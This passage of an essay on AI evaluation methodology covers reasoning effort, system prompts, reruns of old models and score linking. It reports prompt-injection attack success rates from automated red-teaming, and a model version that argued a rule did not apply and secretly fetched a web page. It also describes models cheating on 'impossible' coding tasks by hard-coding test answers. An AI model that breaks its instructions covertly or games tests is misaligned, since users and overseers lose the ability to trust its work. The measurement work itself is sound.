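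The upper bound is also not a strict limit. Vending-Bench shows that a model may score best below maximum effort, and OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on potential capability because better prompts, better scaffolds or longer runs could elicit more capability.

The policy also makes trends harder to interpret. The product's settings determine the "lowest deployed effort", so the amount of reasoning it involves can change from one release to the next. If reasoning time at the lowest setting doubles in the next model, the safety score may rise or fall for that reason alone.

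### How effort changes violation rates

Testing at low effort would be a cautious choice if thinking always made models safer. Published violation rates for every effort level are hard to find, but Anthropic's prompt-injection tests compare some models with thinking on and off. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards. The first four rows come from tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker.

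| Model and test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, coding | 12.7% | 45.3% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser | 50.7% | 47.3% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |

In coding, thinking cut the success rate by half or more for three of the four models. Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison, because no safety classifier diverted its requests to another model. Opus 5's success rate was higher with thinking, though the difference was smaller. However, the older Opus 4.8 answered some of Opus 5's requests, and thinking may have changed which ones.

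With thinking on, Opus 4.8 was much less vulnerable in the coding test but much more vulnerable in the browser test. Attackers breached 81 of the 129 browser environments with thinking on and 60 with it off. The sample is small, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance. However, both sets of browser runs went through Claude Cowork, and Anthropic later wrote that users can't disable thinking there. The two configurations evidently differed, but perhaps not in the way their labels suggest.

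A model that thinks longer has more chance to notice that an instruction came from a web page and not from its user, but also more chance to find a reason to break a rule. Anthropic describes a near-final version of Opus 5 that was instructed not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. The model cited the rule in its thinking, argued that the rule could not apply to this case, and then fetched the page that way without telling the user.

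Effort also changes how much work agents do. Anthropic says that in long tasks at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early. An agent that skips a check might delete a paid invoice along with the drafts, but one that stops early might never reach the folder, so low effort could raise or lower the violation rate. OpenAI's low-effort safety tests may represent ordinary use, but they don't necessarily show the worst case.

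### Runs labelled "without thinking"

In 2026, Gray Swan discovered that it had mislabelled some of its results in earlier Anthropic system cards. It had run Shade against Claude models with thinking on and off. For the runs meant to be without thinking, its software left the thinking parameter unset. This worked until Anthropic changed the default for its latest models, so that an unset parameter turned on adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think. The "without thinking" figures for the Claude 5 models therefore came from models that could think.

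Anthropic disclosed the error in the Fable 5.1 card and published corrected figures. The earlier figures in the table are from the Opus 5 card. The Sonnet 5 figures had already appeared in Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card.

| Successful attempts, no probes | With thinking, earlier → later card | "Without thinking", mislabelled → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% → 2.68% | 0.41% → 3.61% |
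| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.31% → 0.30% | 0.29% → 0.15% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% → 0.18% | 0.39% → 3.57% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% → 2.25% | 6.04% → 4.86% |

The correction matters most for Opus 5 in computer use. The earlier card suggested that thinking made no difference there, but with the right labels, attacks succeeded about 20 times as often without thinking (100 of 2,800 attempts, compared with 5 with thinking). The mistake also exaggerated the improvement over Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is not a Claude 5 model, so its attack success rate of 6.21% without thinking was presumably correct. Opus 5 appeared to have cut that rate by 94%, but the corrected reduction is 43%.

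Some of the change could come from fallback answers, which the later card included for the first time. But at Opus 4.8's rate of 6.21%, fallbacks alone would produce Opus 5's 3.57% only if they made up more than half of its requests. Fable 5.1, whose classifiers trigger more readily, passed on only 10% of its requests in this test.

In coding, the rise from 0.41% to 3.61% combines two changes of setup, and most of it probably comes from the fallbacks rather than the labels. Opus 5's rate with thinking rose almost fivefold between the cards, although that label had always been correct. In the later test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests.

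Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and correcting its labels changed little. Both of its original computer-use runs had thinking available, which made them an accidental repeat test, but attackers succeeded in 2.25% of attempts in one and 6.04% in the other. Either adaptive thinking gave the model less thinking than the explicit setting, or results from only 14 scenarios vary widely. Either way, the corrected gap between 2.25% and 4.86% is weak evidence that thinking protects Sonnet 5 in this test.

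Checking the number of reasoning tokens would have caught the error. OpenAI's API and similar services report how many each response used, and a run without thinking should use none. An evaluator can make the harness stop when the count does not match the run's label. Setting every parameter explicitly, even when the default is right, protects against later changes to the defaults.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

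In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that Claude had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API that developers use directly was unaffected, so this is close to a natural experiment in which only the settings and prompts changed and the models stayed the same.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
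| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic already knew from its tests that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter, but it misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence.

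The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. Claude's context still included its edits and commands, but progressively less of the reasoning behind them. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that ran from start to finish without a pause would not reproduce it. Staff also used a different build from the public one. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how the software displayed thinking hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public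 build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

The word limits allowed Claude at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added them because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits.

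A 3% drop in one evaluation out of many could be a chance result that engineers noticed because they were looking for a cause. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give a margin of error. Removing the line was still reasonable, since it had little benefit beyond shorter messages.

The timing would have made any before-and-after comparison in Claude Code hard to interpret. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, the day the word limits took effect. According to All Things How, Claude Code's default effort also rose to xhigh that day, which roughly doubles token use on long tasks compared with high. Someone who compared Opus 4.6 on April 15 with Opus 4.7 on April 17 would have measured the combined effect of the new model, the higher effort level and the harmful word limits.

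The incident can't show how much each of the three changes contributed to the complaints. The changes affected different users at different times, which is partly why Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public build.

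### A system prompt that reverses a trend

The instruction added in Claude Code seemed to hurt two models equally, but a system prompt can also help one model far more than another. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) compares Sonnet 5.5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on 1,350 pairs of requests about 150 political topics. The requests in each pair ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. Another Claude model grades the answers, including whether they acknowledge other points of view.

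Anthropic ran the test twice, once through its API with no added instructions and once set up as on claude.ai, where the system prompt instructs Claude to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints.

| Acknowledges other viewpoints | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Change between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface, no system prompt | 45.7% | 41.4% | −4.3 |
| claude.ai, with system prompt | 52.9% | 60.2% | +7.3 |
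| Difference between settings | +7.2 | +18.8 | |

Someone who used only the first row would report a small decline, while someone who used only the second would report a clear improvement. The difference between the two changes (the interaction) is 11.6 points, which is larger than either change. With 1,350 independent pairs, the standard error of each change would be about 2 points, so the improvement is well supported and the decline is less certain.

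Both rows are accurate. The first shows the behaviour a developer gets when using the API without adding instructions, and the second shows what a visitor to claude.ai gets. A plausible explanation is that Sonnet 5.5 follows its instructions more closely and volunteers other viewpoints less often when nobody asks for them, though the test does not establish this.

Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 on even-handedness, which the grader judges by whether both requests in a pair get answers of similar depth and quality. Its lead shrank from 11.7 points without the system prompt to 3.3 points with it, because the prompt raised Sonnet 5's score from 86.2% to 95.7%.

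That 9.5-point rise helps show how much system prompts could affect comparisons between companies. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 89% on Anthropic's even-handedness test. Anthropic cautioned that it had tested GPT-5 without a system prompt and that other settings also differed. If a prompt had helped GPT-5 half as much as one later helped Sonnet 5, it would have nearly closed the 5-point gap.

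Refusals of harmful requests show a similar reversal. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports the share of single requests to which a model gave a harmless response:

| Harmless responses | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface, no system prompt | 96.34% | 94.67% |
| claude.ai, with system prompt | 98.54% | 99.53% |

Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses about one and a half times as often as Opus 5, but with the prompt it did so about a third as often. Both differences exceed the stated margins of error. The prompt also increased refusals of benign requests, from 0% to 0.34% for Fable 5.1 and from 0.09% to 0.47% for Opus 5.

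A model's score on claude.ai can also improve because Anthropic changed the system prompt. Before Fable 5.1 was released, Anthropic's policy experts noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as a way of coping, and the company added an instruction against this to the claude.ai prompt. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% with the claude.ai prompt. If Opus 5 ran with an older prompt, its 90% on claude.ai is not a fair baseline for Fable 5.1. Running both models with both prompts would show how much of the change came from the prompt.

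## Rerunning old models on the new setup

Testing each of two models with the same two system prompts gives four scores, enough to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the prompt. The same design works when a developer has replaced the tasks, the grader or the scaffold. Evaluators usually have only three of the four scores.

### The crossed design

The evaluator first chooses which old models to rerun. The direct predecessor is essential, and one or two older models help to show whether the new setup affects weak and strong models alike. Each should be the exact snapshot that produced the published score, which may not be the released version. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 notes that its results on a blackmail scenario come from models still in training, which were very similar but not identical to the released versions.

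The evaluator then runs every model several times on each task in both setups, within the same few days so that server conditions match. Let yₜ(m, v) be the average score of model m on task t in setup v, with v1 the old setup and v2 the new one. For a task that is the same in both, the change for model m is

Dₜ(m) = yₜ(m, v2) − yₜ(m, v1)

Averaged over all tasks, Dₜ(old) is the setup effect on the old model, Dₜ(new) − Dₜ(old) is the interaction, and yₜ(new, v2) − yₜ(old, v2) is the same-setup difference between the models. The standard error of each average is the standard deviation of the task-level differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

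Pairing by task makes these estimates more precise because a hard task is usually hard in both setups. Suppose a model's scores on 200 tasks have a standard deviation of 45 points in each setup and a correlation of 0.8 between setups. The setup effect then has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 4.5 for an evaluator who ignored the pairing. If the two models' changes are independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.8 points, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the setup effect takes twice as many tasks.

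Similar tasks add less information than unrelated ones. METR sorts its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families and uses a *hierarchical bootstrap* to allow for this. The bootstrap draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the result. The spread of results over many draws gives a confidence interval. An evaluator comparing two models should use the same tasks for both in each draw. METR draws tasks separately for each model, so its published intervals are a poor guide to the uncertainty of a difference between two models.

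An evaluator can't pair tasks that exist in only one setup. If both the tasks and the software have changed, the evaluator can run the old tasks on the new software first, then switch to the new tasks.

### The score that is usually missing

Evaluators usually run both models on the new setup and take the old model's score on the old setup from the previous release. This gives a fair comparison on the new setup and an estimate of how much the change in setup affected the old model's score. Finding out whether the new model would also have led on the old setup requires a fourth score, from running the new model there.

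Since the old model's original score already exists, the full design needs only one more set of runs, with the new model on the old setup. METR made these runs in April 2025, when it tested o3 and o4-mini on both its original tasks and an updated version so that it could place the models on its existing trend line. The extra runs may not be useful if the old test is saturated, because the new model will score near 100% and the interaction between model and setup will mostly reflect that ceiling. A stored score is also weaker evidence than a fresh one, because the model's host or the grader may have changed since.

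If only the grader has changed, rescoring stored transcripts can replace the rerun.

### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR's revision of its time horizons in January 2026 is the best-documented rerun of old models. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express what an AI can do in units of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of success on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

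To calculate a horizon, METR pays experts to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.7, the model should succeed on 73% of half-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

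METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes changes to the task suite and the testing software that were made together. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, with 73 additions and 15 removals, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also updated 53 tasks, some because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors. For 13 of these it changed only the estimate of how long a human takes, so the problem given to models was the same in both versions for 115 of the 228 tasks. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

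METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had one under version 1.0. The table shows seven of them, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| 50% horizon in minutes | Change | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
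| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The oldest models fell and the newer ones rose, which makes progress look faster. METR reports the time it takes for the horizon of the leading models to double:

| Doubling time in days | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (stitched) |
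| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings per year. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, but this explains little of the change. Fitting both trends to only the seven models in the first table gives doubling times of about 174 and 138 days, a similar reduction.

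The trend since 2019 hardly moved, partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It combined their old estimates with new ones for later models, so three of the points that most influence the trend line are identical in both versions. The GPT-4 models lie near the middle of the longer period, where a lower time horizon has little effect on the slope. The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is therefore weak evidence that the new setup preserves the long-run trend.

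The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, although none of the models had changed. Readers can easily mistake this for a change in AI progress. A LessWrong forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, concludes that the update confirms faster progress, but it compares the new trend since 2024 with the old doubling time of seven months, which covered the whole period since 2019. The estimate for that whole period did not change.

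### Separating the tasks from the software

METR ran three models on both suites in both systems, which makes it possible to examine the two changes separately.

| 50% horizon in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks clearly mattered more than the move from Vivaria to Inspect. The new tasks raised its horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect, while the move to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Neither change had much effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, either change alone lowered the horizon by about a third, so the table gives no reason to attribute the drop more to the tasks than to the software.

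METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to chance, and a relatively small share to the software. The results for GPT-4 0314 support this. METR tested that model on the new tasks in Vivaria, so Inspect can't have caused its 35% fall.

The confidence intervals are much wider than most of these differences. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's interval runs from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes in Vivaria and from 2.8 to 12.4 in Inspect. But the intervals mainly reflect how much a horizon would change if the tasks were different, and Vivaria and Inspect ran the same tasks. When METR compared five models task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, even though each model's two intervals overlap heavily. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer in Inspect (164 minutes, compared with 122 in Vivaria), but its task scores did not differ significantly.

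### From 16 to 59 times GPT-4's horizon

Under version 1.0, GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times as long as that of GPT-4 1106, a snapshot from November 2023. Under version 1.1 it was 59 times as long. The revision added almost two doublings to the measured progress between the models, although neither model had changed. GPT-4's measured horizon fell by a factor of 2.4, and GPT-5's rose by a factor of 1.6.

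Both ratios are very uncertain. If the errors for the two models are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 6 to 44 for the old ratio and 21 to 169 for the new one. These intervals overlap, but the change may still be more than noise because the two suites share many tasks. METR did not publish results for either model in both systems, so its tests can't show how much of the change came from the software.

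The same revision also shrank at least one ratio. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's under version 1.0 but 1.5 times as long under version 1.1, so progress in the second half of 2025 looks slower after the revision.

The time-horizon scale may partly explain why GPT-4's horizon fell so much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. In that range, which includes both of GPT-4's estimates (8.5 and 3.6 minutes), a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. Fithian also concludes that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a ratio of 59 is not a reliable measure of how much more capable GPT-5 is.

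METR corrected the calculation itself in March 2026. Its software had included a *regularization* term, a mathematical penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. According to METR's note that month, the penalty tended to lengthen strong models' horizons and shorten weak models', so removing it probably reduced the ratio of 59 somewhat. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR didn't have to rerun any models, because it could recalculate every horizon from stored successes and failures.

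According to the same note, task selection is the main source of uncertainty. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), is consistent with this. It varied how the calculation treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The January revision, which changed the tasks, changed the doubling time since 2023 by 21%.

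METR already called the new suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Comparing horizons from the updated suite with those from January's suite will again require old models that METR has run on both.

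### Epoch AI's numbered versions

Epoch AI numbers the versions of its setup for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. For version 2.0.0, on February 12, 2026, it upgraded the scaffold, computing environments and token limits, then reran key models. Scores rose significantly. The benchmark's default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, so readers don't mistake gains from the upgrade for better models.

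Epoch AI's changelog lists three smaller versions over the next month:

- *2.0.1* (February 13) upgraded Inspect.
- *2.0.2* (February 13) added Claude Code and Codex as alternative scaffolds, corrected the counting of reasoning tokens for Google's models, and added the newer tools that OpenAI designed for its models after GPT-5.1.
- *2.0.3* (March 6) tidied the code that provides those OpenAI tools.

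Epoch AI expected none of these changes to affect existing scores. The new OpenAI tools could not have affected them, because Epoch AI had not yet tested any model that uses those tools. Its expectation about the Inspect upgrade is a prediction, which it could check by rerunning one old model.

Version numbers let readers tell which scores are comparable, and few system cards have anything similar. But version 2.0.0 changed several things at once, so its reruns show only the combined effect of those changes. Epoch AI also reran only key models, so the default graph leaves out some of the history.

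### Refreshed scores in system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic both rerun older models and report the new scores next to those of the latest release. OpenAI also warns generally against comparing results across system cards, and it gives updated versions of a product their own columns. Anthropic's addendum for Opus 4.1 lists specific changes to its tests. Since May 2025, the company had added policy areas to its set of harmful requests and replaced a few prompts, and for this release it tested only in English.

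Neither company usually prints the old model's earlier score beside the refreshed one, as METR does. Readers who want to know the setup effect have to look up the earlier card:

| Harmless responses to harmful requests | May 2025 card | August 2025 addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.43% (± 0.30) | 97.27% (± 0.43) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 98.76% (± 0.29) |

The two headline scores, 98.43% and 98.76%, differ by 0.33 points, which is within the margin of error. On the same setup, the improvement is 1.49 points, well outside the margin, and harmful responses fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. The headline comparison hides most of this improvement because the new setup lowered Opus 4's score by 1.16 points, from 98.43% to 97.27%. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the prompts, the policy areas or the missing languages caused the drop.

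The May card also reports 98.76% for Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological weapons. Someone who used that figure would find no difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

### The correction to the "impossible tasks"

A rerun can also expose a mistake in the original score. Anthropic's "impossible tasks" are coding problems that look like ordinary user requests but have no honest solution, for instance because one of the software tests contains a deliberate bug. The model can either admit that it can't finish or cheat, perhaps by writing code that returns the expected answer for that one test. Anthropic runs the tasks once with minimal instructions and once with a request not to cheat. These are the cheating rates with the request:

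| | May 2025 card | Corrected in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 18% |

Opus 4.1 would appear to cheat more than three times as often as its predecessor when compared with the predecessor's original rate of 5%, but the corrected baseline shows practically no change. The correction also reversed the order of the two older models.

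Anthropic says in a footnote to the addendum that it found an error in the original figure for Opus 4, but doesn't say what the error was. It had also enlarged the sample, which slightly changed the rates measured without the request. The footnote doesn't make clear whether Sonnet 4's rate changed from 10% to 7% because of an error or because of the larger sample.

The addendum appeared on August 5. Anthropic corrected the original card on September 2, with a footnote and a changelog entry, but left the text under the table unchanged. According to that text, Opus 4 did best when asked not to cheat, which suggests that it may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. The text also puts the reduction in cheating from this request at "over 9×" for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. Both models cheated 51% of the time without the request, so the corrected figures in the table imply reductions of 2.7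 times for Opus 4 and 7.3 times for Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4 did best.

The addendum corrects a second error, which affected two of the five scores on a test of whether models can help evade the screening of DNA orders. The original card's September changelog does not mention this error. When a baseline changes, a correction helps readers most if it appears in every document that contains the old figure and gives the old value, the new value and the cause.

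### Which old models get a rerun

Evaluators can't rerun some old models because the developers have withdrawn them, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. An evaluator who knows the withdrawal date can run the model before then. METR did this with GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview, running them on the new tasks shortly before they became unavailable. Inspect was evidently not ready in time, so the estimates for these two models combine new tasks with old software. Evaluators can still rerun a withdrawn model that had downloadable weights if they have kept a copy and software that can run it. For other withdrawn models, they have to rely on statistical linking.

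By the time of the rerun, a product name may refer to a newer version of the model, as with GPT-5.5 Instant. Any score change that seems to come from the new setup then also includes the effect of the model update. Using dated snapshots prevents this where developers offer them.

Reruns also take time. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, and an evaluation usually takes one to two weeks because servers fail, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious successes. Rerunning all 33 models would have meant about 33,000 runs. METR therefore skipped models that were far behind the leaders at release, since they were unlikely to affect the trend. This choice is fairly safe because METR could make it without seeing the new results, but it leaves less evidence about how the new setup affects weaker models.

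Choosing which old models to rerun by their published scores can make a new setup appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose three old models are equally good, with a true score of 60%, and each published score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest published score will average about 62.5%. An evaluator who reruns only that model as "the previous best" should expect its score to fall by about 2.5 points even if the setup has not changed. Using the original score as the baseline would make the new model look worse than it is. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the models in advance by release date, or rerun all three.

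Evaluators can save money by rerunning old models on only part of the suite. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and it generally did better than an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. That was enough to support a rough judgement that the new model was on trend. But tasks this hard can't show whether a new model has become worse at easier work, and they still weren't hard enough to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. A random sample of tasks from every level of difficulty would be better for estimating a setup effect.

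### Whether a rerun is fair to an old model

Even a complete rerun may understate an old model's ability. Developers and evaluators write new scaffolds with current models in mind. A new scaffold may require a format for tool calls that the old model rarely saw in training, and its prompt may leave out instructions that the old model needs but newer ones don't. Any points the old model loses because of this poor compatibility then count as progress by the new model.

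When METR ran the same set of old tasks in both setups, Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 13 times as long as GPT-4o's in Vivaria and 27 times as long in Inspect. The confidence intervals are wide, and only GPT-4o's change was statistically significant. METR concludes that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold or its prompts, and that they performed slightly better in Vivaria. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could not have used the new scaffold without major changes.

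In a safety test, an old model that works poorly with the new setup can look safer than it is, because an agent that can't operate its tools has few opportunities to do harm, such as deleting the wrong file.

The usual response is to adapt the scaffold to the old model while keeping the tasks, grader, metric and limits the same. Before the main test, METR already tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes spurious failures. Doing the same for an old model would give the old and new models a similar chance to show what they can do.

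As with any tuned scaffold, the result then depends partly on the evaluator's effort, and the two models no longer have strictly the same setup. Epoch AI avoids some of this work by giving every model two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, whose designs have changed little over several generations. But OpenAI's models after GPT-5.1 now get newer tools of their own. If those tools help, they will account for part of any gain over GPT-5 on this benchmark.

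The most informative solution is to report the old model's score both in the shared scaffold and in one adapted to that model. Suppose a new model scores 60% in the shared scaffold and its predecessor scores 50%, but the predecessor scores 58% after the evaluator adapts the scaffold to it. A customer who uses the shared scaffold will gain 10 points by switching to the new model. When each model has a scaffold that suits it, the gain is only 2 points, which could easily be chance with a few hundred tasks.

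## Linking scores when old models cannot be rerun

Once a developer withdraws a model, evaluators can't rerun it. Exam boards have a similar problem because they can't call back last year's pupils to sit this year's exam. They use *linking*, which relies on overlap between two exams to estimate how pupils who sat different exams would compare on the same one.

Two tests can overlap by sharing items or test-takers. Specialists can analyse each test separately and then align the results, or estimate item difficulty and ability together from all the answers. Both methods require an overlap between the tests, either directly or through a third test.

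### Ability and difficulty on one scale

*Item response theory*, the usual basis for linking, models the chance that a test-taker passes an item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a is 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and a model one unit below passes it 27% of the time. The *Rasch model* is a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. In a safety test, a pass may mean refusing a harmful request, so θ can describe a tendency instead of a skill.

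The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged (Land and Bikel, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). Multiplying every ability and difficulty by a positive constant also leaves the predictions unchanged if the discriminations are divided by that constant. Two separate analyses can therefore give the same item different difficulties, but shared items let us convert between their scales.

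In an invented example, an old and a new test have five items each, three of which appear on both. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and in each analysis, zero is the average ability of the models covered.

| Item | Difficulty in old analysis | Difficulty in new analysis | New analysis on old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | −2.0 | – | – |
| Old 2 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Shared 1 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
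| Shared 2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Shared 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| New 1 | – | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| New 2 | – | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The shared items look 1.5 units easier in the new analysis because the newer models are stronger on average. Adding 1.5 to every new figure puts it on the old scale. Suppose a withdrawn model had an ability of 0.5 in the old analysis, which gives an expected score of 72.5% on the old test. A new model has an ability of 0.5 in the new analysis, or 2.0 on the old scale, and an expected score of 68.8% on the new test. Although the new model's score is lower, the formula predicts that the withdrawn model would have scored only 42.4% if rerun on the new test, about 26 points less than the new model.

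Real items don't all shift by the same amount. If their shifts vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the average shift has a standard error of about 0.29 with three shared items and 0.05 with 100. More items don't help if they have all drifted in the same direction.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what American pupils know. Its 1986 results suggested that, in two years, reading had become substantially worse among 9- and 17-year-olds but slightly better among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris et al., 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). In January 1988, Education Week reported that this unexplained pattern had delayed the results by at least four months (Rothman, 1988). It was apparently the first such anomaly in NAEP's 18-year history.

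NAEP had planned several changes for that year. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups and a move from three testing periods to one in the spring. The design also covered four subject areas, including reading, science and mathematics.

Officials doubted that pupils' reading had really declined, and their 1988 report left out comparisons with earlier years. According to Education Week (1990), they also agreed to use the 1988 assessment to check whether the 1986 results were genuine. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Testing specialists still cite the episode as a warning against altering a test that is used to track change over time.

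Tests can share questions and still break that rule. The same question can be harder when it comes late in a long booklet or when pupils have less time. Linking would then make the harder conditions look like a fall in ability.

The anomaly also damaged trust in the assessment. Education Week (1988) quoted a complaint that if people look for other explanations for every surprising result, the assessment is "not doing us much good".

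### Linking language models

AI evaluators have begun to adopt these methods. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to add datasets to a suite without rerunning every model. The researchers run a group of reference models on the first dataset, use their answers to estimate its item parameters, and choose representative items as anchors. For each new dataset, they estimate its parameters while keeping those of the old anchors fixed. A later model answers only the anchors, and the researchers use those answers to estimate its abilities and predict its scores on the full datasets.

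With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average. On six datasets with 395 models, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. Averaging 100 random questions did almost as well, at 0.91, but the gap was larger with 25 questions (0.88 for the predictions against 0.82 for averaging). For comparing releases, the main benefit is that results from different times stay on one scale.

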